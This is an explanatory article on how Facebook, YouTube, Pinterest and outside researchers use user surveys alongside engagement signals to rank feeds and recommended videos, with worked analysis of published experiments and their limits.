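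The second method gives weight to rare answers, but it estimates only which button people would press if they had to choose, not whether they care enough to press one. It also assumes that people who answer resemble those with similar histories who do not.

Training the model on likes first makes it more accurate when survey answers are scarce, but much of its information about users who don't answer surveys still comes from engagement. Meta found that users sometimes liked a post and then asked to see less of the same kind, possibly because they had seen enough of it. The model can learn the difference between liking a post and wanting more like it only in the second stage of training.

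### Did Facebook always choose engagement?

The team behind the first "bad for the world" model had a version that worked, but gave it up when sessions, a measure of retention rather than engagement, fell. This decision is the best evidence for the common criticism that Facebook sacrificed quality whenever it conflicted with engagement, though the conflict here was with retention. Cunningham, a former Facebook data scientist, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention.

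If that is right, a short test can lead a company to reject changes that would serve its own goal. In the holdout described earlier, for example, Facebook users with fewer quality scores in their ranking were more active after a month but less active after two years. The fall in sessions in the "bad for the world" experiment might also have reversed, but there is good reason to doubt it. The holdout mainly concerned clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements, and Cunningham argues that demoting such low-quality material helps retention. Partisan speech, hate speech and nudity, however, tend to attract and retain users. Platforms that asked users directly about this material were often disappointed to find that they felt fairly positive about it. The posts that users called bad for the world probably included both kinds of material. Only a long holdout could have shown which effect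 was larger, and there is no public record of one.

Fear of a political reaction, as well as concern about engagement, stood in the way of changes of this sort. One of Facebook's scores for news quality relied on asking users how informative they found news content. Gizmodo Australia quotes an employee who wrote that the company had blocked an improvement to this score "primarily based on policy concerns". Staff expected Republicans to accuse the company of censorship, even though one supposed attraction of surveys was that they protected it from such accusations.

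Roose and colleagues describe two similar disputes. Facebook employees proposed notifying people who had interacted with false news, as the company already did for Covid-19 misinformation, and others built a model to demote posts that provoked many hateful comments. People familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed the notifications and limited the demotions to groups because both would mainly affect the political right. Rosen disputed this, saying that the notifications had been less effective than hoped and that demoting Pages for their followers' comments could be unfair and would invite sabotage. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, said Facebook never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

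Facebook's later treatment of politics is harder to fit to the critics' claim. In 2021, the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, drawing on a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, says that complaints about misinformation then rose and that donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Users also disliked the change. Facebook still kept the general policy, and said in January 2023 that it had settled on changes that reduced political content, according to The Washington Times (2023). Social Media Today reports that engagement did not rise, but that Zuckerberg had hoped less political content would help restore growth in usage, so the policy was not simply a sacrifice of usage for quality.

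Facebook did not maximise clicks and comments at every opportunity. It accepted that people would spend less time on Facebook in 2018, raised the weight of publisher quality in 2020 without knowing how this would affect engagement, and stopped using two of its main engagement signals to rank political content. But the public record contains no case in which Facebook permanently kept a ranking change that it knew would reduce how often people returned. That record is incomplete because it comes mostly from leaks, which are more likely to concern controversies than quiet improvements.

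### The surveys' place in ranking today

Meta has said more about which predictions it uses than about how much weight it gives them. In June 2023 it published a list of the main predictions for posts from friends, groups and Pages, which it announced in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023). The list has three groups, and Meta tends to use the models in the top group most frequently. That group includes the chance that a user will click, share, watch or interact with a post. The second group includes the chance that a user will find a post worth their time or a news article informative. Meta says the effect of each prediction varies with the user and the type of post.

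How often Facebook uses a prediction is a poor guide to how much it affects ranking, because the prediction could enter every post's score with a tiny weight or a few posts' scores with a large one. Meta does not publish Facebook's weights, so outsiders cannot do the calculation that X's code allows or tell how much engagement Facebook would give up to show a post that people are more likely to call worthwhile.

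More recent descriptions give the surveys less prominence. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated on June 24, 2026, says that the system scores about 500 posts. The document lists ten significant predictions, including whether a user will scroll past a post, open a link or press "Show more", but none is of a survey answer. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated the same day, covers posts from accounts the user does not follow. Its ten predictions include time spent looking, likes, shares, screenshots and presses on the X, but again no survey answers.

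Facebook has not necessarily dropped the surveys. Each document presents its list as only some of the significant predictions, and Meta's longer explanation of the feed still describes the "worth your time" question. Facebook also uses surveys for video, and PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports thousands of responses a day. For ordinary posts, the public evidence shows at most that "worth your time" was a secondary signal in 2023, and its current weight is unknown.

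The uncertainty matters most for politics, where Facebook had tested the survey against misinformation. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop holding back political content, and that it would also change its fact-checking and moderation. The psychoftech newsletter's *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* called the algorithm changes "the least clear and likely the most impactful" of the three. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, Meta says it will treat politics more like other subjects and may recommend political posts from accounts that people do not follow. Users can adjust how much political content they see. Meta says it uses "direct and indirect signals" to rank these posts, but does not specify whether the direct ones include surveys.

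Early data suggest the reversal had an effect. Talaga and colleagues studied 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and found that reactions fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. Reactions to 21 other pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose meanwhile, so a general decline in Facebook use cannot explain the fall. Low-quality news sources lost the most reactions and regained the most after the policy ended. The study counted reactions rather than views, and its data stop on February 13, 2025, weeks after the announcement. The recovery had also begun around the November 2024 election, which would have increased interest in news anyway.

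## Survey models in Facebook's video recommendations since 2025

Meta's current descriptions of the main Facebook feed contain little about surveys, but its staff have published detailed accounts of two models that predict survey answers about recommended videos. One predicts whether a video matches the viewer's interests, and the other predicts whether the viewer expects to return for more videos like it.

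Engagement is especially hard to interpret for short videos, because people swipe through whatever comes next instead of choosing what to open. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), which describes a ranking model at YouTube, explains that a long view may mean enjoyment or passive watching, and a short one may mean dislike or quick satisfaction. Video length also distorts the measurements, since ranking by seconds watched favours long videos and ranking by the fraction watched favours short ones.

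### The interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which it uses for Facebook Reels, the app's short-video feed. Each day Facebook asks viewers in a random share of viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta wants the answers to reflect a video's sound, production style and mood as well as its topic, because these also affect whether it suits someone.

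Meta weights the survey answers to correct for uneven sampling and for people who ignore the question. If one heavy user in ten answers but only one light user in a hundred, each light user's answer has to count ten times as much for the two groups to be represented in proportion to their size. Weighting can correct only for differences Meta can measure, such as age or activity. If bored viewers skip the survey more often than otherwise similar viewers who enjoy the videos, the weighted answers will still be too favourable.

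Facebook collects thousands of answers a day, very few compared with the number of views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* gives figures for a similar survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those, so it gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000.

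Facebook's engineers dealt with the shortage by building a small model on top of the main ranking model, which already predicts many kinds of engagement. The small model takes those predictions, along with some new features describing the user's behaviour and the video. It learns how they relate to the survey answers, which the engineers reduced to "match" or "no match". Like Facebook's earlier survey models, it depends heavily on engagement data but can weigh the predictions differently. For example, it could discount a high predicted watch time when the predicted chance of a like is low.

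Kuaishou's engineers instead gave the survey answers their own small set of parameters inside the main ranking model, so that the far more plentiful behavioural data would not outweigh the answers. The model also learns from new answers as they arrive.

Facebook uses UTIS at two stages. In late ranking, the predicted probability of a match enters the final formula, modestly boosting videos with high predicted interest and demoting those with low. In early ranking, when the system is still gathering candidates, Facebook uses UTIS to revise its profile of each user's interests and look for videos that fit. It also trains the models that gather candidates to imitate UTIS's predictions. The early stage matters because late ranking can only reorder the videos already gathered, so it cannot promote a niche video the system never found.

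### How well UTIS identifies interests

Meta compared UTIS with the rules it had previously used to infer interest:

| Measure | Meaning | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all classifications that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Of the videos classified as matches, the share that viewers called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos viewers called matches, the share that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

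Social Media Today mixed up these measures when it reported that the match between Meta's recommendations and users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. The first number is the old precision and the second is the new accuracy. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12. Neither measure is the share of videos in people's feeds that matched their interests.

That share can be estimated for the test data, however. Call it m. A method makes two kinds of error, missing true matches and wrongly classifying other videos as matches, so

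1 − accuracy = m × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Both columns of the table give m ≈ 0.39, so of 1,000 videos, about 393 matched the viewer's interests. The earlier rules classified about 369 videos as matches, of which about 178 were correct, while UTIS classified about 411 as matches, of which about 260 were correct. Calling every video a mismatch would have been correct 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules were. Precision and recall are therefore better evidence of UTIS's value than accuracy, since a method that finds no matches can still be reasonably accurate.

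Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved, but gives no figure. It doesn't report the length of the tests or the margins of error either.

Meta judged the model by answers to the same question it had been trained to predict, so the better ratings are not an independent check, but they do show that the predictions held up for new viewers and videos. The rise in engagement is more surprising, because the existing formula already weighted predicted engagement. One possible explanation is that early ranking brought in videos that the old system would not have considered. Meta reports that the approach led to more niche, high-quality videos and fewer generic popular ones.

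Meta kept UTIS and in January 2026 described it as one of the inputs to its ranking system, but its influence is harder to establish. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated on June 19, 2026, lists ten significant predictions, including how long someone will watch a reel, whether they will finish it and whether they will ask to see less like it. None of the ten is a prediction of a survey answer. But Meta has explained that such documents cover only the ten most important prediction models, so UTIS may still be in use with less influence than those ten. That would fit Meta's description of the UTIS boost as modest.

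### Asking viewers whether they will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), tested a different question, asking viewers how likely they were to come back to the app "to view more posts like this". All eight authors work at Meta. They call the app only a large social media platform, but the two questions they used for comparison suggest that it is Facebook. One is identical to UTIS's question, and the other is a version of Facebook's "worth your time" question.

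The Facebook surveys ran in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared at random immediately after videos, including videos that viewers had skipped. This is an advantage over Kuaishou's design, which shows the questionnaire only after seven seconds or half the video and so misses recommendations that people reject at once.

Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day. Returning meant watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos, so opening the app briefly by accident did not count. Their baseline model already knew a great deal about each user, including 28 days of past engagement, activity on the same day, reactions to the video, age group and time on the platform. They added the answers to one survey question at a time:

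| Question added | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Matches your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |
| Worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |

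AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who returned than to one who did not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Low-signal users are those with little past engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues say the new question helped more with these users, which is true of AUC but not of accuracy. An answer of "very likely" raised a low-signal user's predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, share or comment did.

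The question about returning was clearly the best predictor, and "worth your time" added nothing. But predicting who will return is a different task from choosing videos that make people return. Someone about to go on holiday may answer "unlikely" regardless of the video, and someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after a dull one. The baseline accounts for past habits, but it does not capture people's plans or whether they are getting tired of the app. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from what users know about themselves. Comparing the same person's answers about different videos could separate this from the effect of the video, but the retention model uses only one answer per user.

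The interest question did not significantly improve the next-day predictions, yet Meta reports that using it in UTIS increased retention. Ranking by "worth your time" could likewise bring people back, despite that question's failure in this comparison.

### The boost and demotion rule

To use the new question in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict how a user would answer it about a given video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them had made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. As with UTIS, the model's inputs include existing predictions of engagement.

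The predicted probability of a positive answer, p, then adjusts the video's existing score:

Final score = existing score + boost − demotion

Boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

Demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

Here α and β set the strength of the adjustments, and Bakhshi and colleagues do not publish either value. Every video above the upper threshold gets the same boost, so a video at 0.77 gains as much as one at 0.95. The demotion grows as p falls, so a video at 0.37 loses 0.01β, while one at 0.18 loses 0.20β. Videos between the thresholds keep their existing scores.

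This rule changes a video's score only when the model is fairly confident, whereas a simple weighted prediction would change every score. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of positive predictions would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of negative predictions would be. About two in five demotions are therefore mistakes, but videos just below the lower threshold lose very little.

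Bakhshi and colleagues tested the rule in a 14-day A/B experiment. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Communication activity | +0.052 ± 0.039 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527 ± 0.095 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| Ratio of reports to likes | −0.825 ± 0.075 |
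| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper's column heading gives the results as percentage changes, while the caption and text call them percentage points. Percentage changes make more sense, because sessions per user is a count and cannot rise by a percentage point. A fall of 2.6 percentage points in "not interested" feedback would also require viewers to have given it on at least 2.6% of occasions, which is unlikely because people rarely press that button.

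On that reading, the experiment produced about three extra sessions for every 10,000 (plausible range 0.4 to 5.6). No single user would notice the difference, but an app with a billion sessions a day would gain about 300,000. The reductions in complaints were much larger and more certain. The table includes only statistically significant changes, so it does not show which other measures stayed the same. Bakhshi and colleagues call the model ready for production but do not say whether the company kept it after the experiment.

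### Do the surveys serve users or retention?

Bakhshi and colleagues argue that optimising for users' stated intentions can resolve old conflicts between growth and responsibility. Their experiment gives some support for this, because people opened the app slightly more often while reporting and rejecting fewer videos. UTIS also raised survey ratings and engagement. But Facebook's first "bad for the world" model reduced sessions in 2020, so whether a survey conflicts with the company's goals may depend partly on the question.

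But a company that chooses a survey question because it predicts retention may end up with another measure of retention. In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), Meta said it determined whether something had long-term value by asking people, for example, whether a post was worth their time. The standard was therefore the users' own answers. *Retentive Relevance* instead compares survey questions by how well they predict whether people come back the next day. "Worth your time" came last in overall accuracy and AUC, although it is the most direct question about whether the user benefited. The comparison did not test which question best measures that benefit.

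Companies have plenty of room for this kind of selection. Participants in the 2023 workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that whether a survey model tracks long-term retention depends on how the question is worded and how retention is defined. Kuaishou's engineers also checked their question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", against behaviour. Satisfied viewers engaged more than usual and dissatisfied ones less, and the engineers took this as evidence that the question was valid. Some agreement is reassuring, but a company that prefers questions whose answers match engagement will tend to discard those that could reveal a problem with engagement as a measure.

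Choosing a survey question for retention does little harm if the alternatives would favour the same videos. Bakhshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between people's average answers about returning and about whether videos were worth their time. The correlation was 0.69 for subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself, but only 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. The two sets of answers therefore match least for the kind of entertainment that people might expect to keep watching without thinking it a good use of their time.

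The fall in complaints is evidence against the more cynical reading, because a ranking that simply drew people back would not necessarily annoy them less. But people may not complain about videos they enjoy at the time and later regret. A better test would have asked both groups in the experiment the "worth your time" question, as Facebook did when it changed its ranking using the hide button. Bakhshi and colleagues were already using the question, but they report no such comparison. Their results support the claim that the survey reduced annoyance, but not that people thought their time was better spent.

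Judging survey questions by next-day return could favour one that works less well over a longer period, because early gains in use can reverse, as they did in Facebook's holdout with fewer quality scores. The preprint of *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) claimed that its survey measure captured longer-term intentions. The published version acknowledges that the next-day predictions and 14-day experiment "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", although its subtitle still includes "Long-Term User Value". It also notes that a question about one video misses the rest of the session and the order in which videos appeared. In the conference's ethics checklist, Bakhshi and colleagues state that they discuss the risk of optimising for retention at the expense of well-being, but the discussion section they cite doesn't mention it.

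YouTube has tested a way to avoid depending on one question. Chang and colleagues treat watching, likes, dislikes and survey answers as imperfect measurements of an underlying value that nobody observes directly. Their model first estimates how much of each signal is predictable from the video's length, the user's habits and the session. It then explains the rest with three hidden quantities: how much people watch, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The final score leaves out how actively people respond, because a strong response could be a complaint. In a 14-day test on YouTube Shorts, the model raised the company's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without significant harm to the other measures the company monitored. YouTube chose the main measure itself, and the paper does not define it.

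## Satisfaction surveys at YouTube and Pinterest

The Shorts model followed a series of changes at YouTube, which moved its recommendations from clicks towards watch time in 2012 and added survey answers in 2017. Pinterest, an app on which people save images called Pins to themed boards, has used surveys more narrowly, to learn which images people find attractive. Executives at both companies say that serving users in this way is also good for business, but the companies' published experiments support only part of that claim.

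### From clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering who has long worked on YouTube's recommendations, explained the problem with ranking videos by clicks in a 2021 YouTube post. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a video that seems to show them, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video, perhaps several, and each click counts in favour of a video that disappointed them. When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%.

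That fall did not necessarily harm viewers, because a person who finds the match straight away generates fewer views than one who finds it on the fourth attempt. Cunningham and colleagues report that the change raised retention in the long run, but the source they cite, Goodrow's post, doesn't mention retention. The episode shows that YouTube was willing to give up one engagement measure for another it trusted more, but it is weak evidence about what viewers gained.

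Watch time then became a target in its own right. YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).

### Asking viewers how good a video was

Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials were a waste. While watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace, he noticed that YouTube's data contained nothing about how much a viewer had liked it. In January 2017, YouTube began using answers from a continuing survey of nearly 10% of its users, Arab News reported late that year. One version offered five answers about a video from the past week, from "one of the best" through "about average" to "one of the worst". Another YouTube scale,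 which ended in "absolutely outstanding", had four favourable answers out of five. The engineers also gave less weight to thumbs up and thumbs down, because people use those buttons for different reasons.

By 2021 YouTube was also asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and had a measure called "valued watchtime" that counted only time spent on videos the viewer gave four or five stars. A model trained on the survey answers predicts ratings for viewers who weren't surveyed, and engineers check its predictions against answers kept out of its training.

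Valued watch time still favours longer videos. If 1,000 people watch a 20-minute video and 40% of them would rate it highly, it produces 8,000 minutes of valued watch time. A 6-minute video watched by the same number of people produces only 5,400, even if 90% would rate it highly. The four-star threshold may also exclude little, since participants in the 2023 workshop found that most answers on five-point scales are fours and fives.

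Surveys also don't measure whether a video is true. Goodrow acknowledged in 2017 that people report satisfaction even with videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and a high rating would spread such a video further. YouTube eventually decided to overrule the surveys using human evaluators, who judge whether videos are misleading or harmful. A model extends their judgments to the whole site, and the system demotes whatever it classifies as "borderline". After YouTube introduced this in 2019, Americans' watch time on recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

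### Two kinds of prediction in one score

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described how YouTube ranked the videos it suggested beside the one a person was watching. The system scored each of a few hundred candidates by predicting both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. "Satisfaction" here therefore includes more than survey answers.

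The system combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tune by hand. Zhao and colleagues don't print the formula, but a common version is

Score = (predicted watch time)^a × (predicted satisfaction)^b

Suppose a video's score is (predicted watch time)^a × (satisfaction)^b, with a equal to 1. Video A has a predicted watch time of 10 minutes and a satisfaction of 0.3, and video B has 6 minutes and 0.6. A has 1.67 times the watch time and B has twice the satisfaction, so B ranks first only if 2^b is greater than 1.67, or b is above about 0.74. With b at 0.5, A would rank first, even though YouTube could truthfully say that satisfaction enters every score.

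The main experiment tested a new model design that shares less between the different prediction tasks, so that learning to predict one action interferes less with learning another. The changes below are relative to a smaller model of the old design:

| Model | Multiplications per prediction | Time watching recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
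| New design, same size | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| New design, larger | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Better predictions improved both measures, and enlarging the old model alone produced more than half of the best gain in ratings. The experiment did not test giving satisfaction more weight at the expense of watch time, which is where a conflict between the two would appear. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. YouTube's papers do not disclose the weights, so outsiders cannot use the papers to confirm or refute this claim.

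YouTube later replaced the hand-built formula. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small model that learns how to combine the predictions, with "user satisfaction on watches" as its main reward. It assumes that a viewer goes down the list and at each video clicks, leaves or moves on. The best order then follows from

Score = P(click) ÷ [P(click) + P(leave)] × (value if the viewer clicks − value if the viewer leaves)

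The value of leaving a page is above zero because people who leave one page often return through another. Setting it to zero would look like an improvement to a team judged only on its own page. When the engineers tried this, satisfaction from the page they were ranking rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

The first version of the system raised YouTube's main satisfaction measure by 0.21%, and adding the model of clicking and leaving raised it by a further 0.66%. YouTube launched both, first beside videos and then on the home page and Shorts. Wu and colleagues call the target long-term satisfaction, although the system learns from the past few days of viewing and the experiments lasted about a week. They refer readers to an earlier paper for the definition of the satisfaction measure.

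Their work also shows that YouTube could publish a trade-off curve, which would be more useful. For each of several weights on satisfaction, the curve would show how much ratings rise and how much watch time or how many return visits YouTube loses. The new system maximises satisfaction while keeping secondary objectives above set limits, and the engineers use live experiments to tune how strongly those objectives count, so YouTube probably already has several points on such a curve. Wu and colleagues don't name the secondary objectives or report how much satisfaction is lost by meeting them.

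### Demoting tabloid-style videos

The closest thing to a public measurement of a trade-off at YouTube concerns a quality score. In 2015 the company noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began demoting them. As described earlier, the demotion reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from remarks by Goodrow in a book by the investor John Doerr.

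Goodrow's 2021 post omits the initial loss and includes only the gain, a 0.5% rise in watch time over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on such videos. The two accounts are compatible if watch time was down by half a percent in the third week and up by the same amount by about the eleventh.

The recovery is similar to the one in Facebook's two-year quality holdout, and it is the best public evidence that YouTube can gain by waiting. It doesn't show that ranking by surveys benefits YouTube, because the demotion used a classifier that gave a video the same label for every viewer, and YouTube published the effect on watch time but not on satisfaction.

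### What YouTube says now

YouTube's public explanation of its algorithm has become simpler. In April 2019, The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* reported that the company was still deciding how a new internal measure called "quality watch time" would work. On a current help page, YouTube says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The page lists survey responses among many signals.

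Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a 2025 interview that YouTube uses surveys, likes and dislikes to learn how people feel about the time they spend, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025*. According to PPC Land, a longer interview was published on September 1, 2026 on a channel that Google runs for video makers. Beaupré gave the example of a viewer who stays to the end of a video hoping for a payoff that never comes, according to *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026), a summary by the software vendor OutlierKit. YouTube uses surveys because it doesn't want to assume that such time was valuable. The signals' weights also vary. For example, time spent might count for more on a television, and likes for more on a phone, where tapping the button is easier.

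Varying weights would make a single published number misleading, but YouTube could still remove the survey predictions for a small group of users and report how ratings, watch time and return visits changed. Outsiders can't run that test. In 2017 the company released neither recommendation nor satisfaction data about individual videos, and OutlierKit notes that video makers still don't see the survey results.

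Before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal and produced company documents that treated viewer engagement as a priority. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time". The goal and the reply could be consistent, since YouTube set the goal before satisfaction became the ranker's main reward. It could also be that the ranking system was optimized for satisfaction while managers pursued daily use. A 2019 strategy paper called driving more frequent daily usage "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing", according to Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026). The project is a campaign group that chose the most damaging passages from the court exhibits, so context may be missing.

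In another exhibit in its selection, from August 2024, YouTube's youth team named "prolonged unintentional use" that displaces sleep and time with friends as one of the two biggest problems for teenagers' well-being. Surveys about individual videos can miss this problem, because a teenager could give five stars to each of thirty short videos and still regret the hour spent watching them.

In March 2026 a jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman. YouTube appealed in July (Huamani, 2026, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*). The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, so the verdict doesn't settle whether surveys improved the recommendations.

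### Pinterest's survey of visual appeal

On Pinterest's engineering blog in December 2025, Kapil, Giemza and colleagues described a survey that asked users, "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" The company chose 1,000 Pins from each of five categories: art, beauty, crafts, home decor and women's fashion. It left out low-quality images to spare respondents, and collected at least ten ratings from 1 to 5 for each Pin.

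Pinterest averaged the ratings, so its model gives an image one score for all users. This is a quality score built from surveys, whereas YouTube and Facebook predict each person's own answer. Kapil and colleagues argue that visual appeal is well suited to averaging users' ratings. Paid reviewers can judge rule-breaking more reliably than users can, and personal relevance varies too much between people for an average to be useful.

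The model learns by comparing two images from the same category and deciding which had the higher average. It incurs a penalty whenever the better image doesn't lead by a required margin:

Penalty = max(0, margin − (score of better image − score of worse image))

If the margin is 0.10 and the scores are 0.62 and 0.55, the penalty is 0.03. Comparing within categories stops the model from simply learning that people like pictures of homes, which received the highest ratings.

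Five thousand images yield about 2.5 million pairs, which Kapil and colleagues describe as a way to expand a small dataset. But the pairs reuse the same 5,000 average ratings, which are noisy. If people's ratings of an image have a standard deviation of one point, two images whose true averages differ by 0.3 will be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Pinterest allows for this by requiring a smaller margin when the averages are less certain.

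Pinterest added the score to its home feed, its search results and the related Pins shown beside an image. Kapil and colleagues report that in A/B tests, fewer sessions included low-quality content, more people found what they were looking for, and users saved more Pins and spent longer on shopping links they clicked. They call this a win for users and the business but publish no effect sizes, test lengths or margins of error for these results. Leif Sigerson, who co-wrote the post, also co-wrote the workshop paper it cites as an expert call for wider use of surveys.

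The post presents the survey as part of Pinterest's commitment to well-being, but the survey question doesn't measure well-being. People may find a picture of a flawless face or kitchen very pleasing and still feel worse about their own.

### Can Pinterest's growth be credited to its ranking?

Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive since June 2022, told Marioni (2025), in *The decision that tanked Pinterest's stock*, that the industry had tuned its systems for view time and that the systems had learned that people look longer at things that upset them. Drivers slow down to look at a crash, but most would decline to see another. Pinterest therefore redesigned its ranking to favour what people consciously choose to see again. If it detects those choices from actions such as saving a Pin, it has largely moved from passive engagement to deliberate engagement.

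Pinterest's business results look mostly good. In June 2025 it had more than 570 million active users, over 40% of them from Generation Z. Its share price was 86% higher than when Ready took over, but 58% below its February 2021 peak.

It is harder to tell whether the ranking change hurt Pinterest's business. Pinterest's shares fell 26% between April 14 and May 5, 2023, but Marioni attributes that to a different decision, making the accounts of users under 16 private by default, so the fall doesn't measure what investors thought of the ranking change. Ready gave no figure for the view time Pinterest lost, if any.

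Ready also credits the private accounts with much of Pinterest's success among young people, saying that Pinterest had "nearly doubled" with them a year later. The same growth can't fully prove that both policies worked. The survey model is an even less likely cause, because Pinterest described it six months after these user figures and gave no launch date. Keeping some users on the old ranking for a long time could show whether the new one brings existing users back more often. But this test would miss people who joined because they had heard that Pinterest was less toxic than its rivals, and that reputation may explain the larger part of the success Ready describes.

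## Outside tests of feeds built from stated preferences

Researchers without access to a platform's systems can't change its ranking formula, but they can copy the posts it selects for someone and ask that person about each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

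A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each participant, while an overlay kept the participant from reading them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and those it made them feel, and said whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They completed 1,730 surveys in total, with some people taking part more than once.

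Everyone rated both timelines, so differences between people can't explain the results. People may see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts, which makes the chronological timeline a useful comparison.

### What engagement ranking changed

In the engagement timeline, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. These percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, on the website of Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute. Tweets in the engagement timeline also made participants feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

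The changes look smaller on the original answer scales. Across all tweets, the anger expressed rose by 0.47 standard deviations, or from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 means "not at all" and 1 means "slightly". Many of the tweets had nothing to do with politics.

Participants wanted the engagement timeline's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from tweets on other subjects. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent much more time on the engagement timeline, even though participants here said they wanted its tweets only slightly more.

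Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, used a separate browser extension and also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets. Both audits describe Twitter before it became X. Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Rebuilding the timeline from people's answers

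Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person's timeline would have contained if Twitter had ranked by stated preference. They pooled the roughly 20 tweets that the person had rated, scored each answer as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. In a second version they also lowered the score of hostile tweets. The preprint, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives these averages:

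| Measure | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
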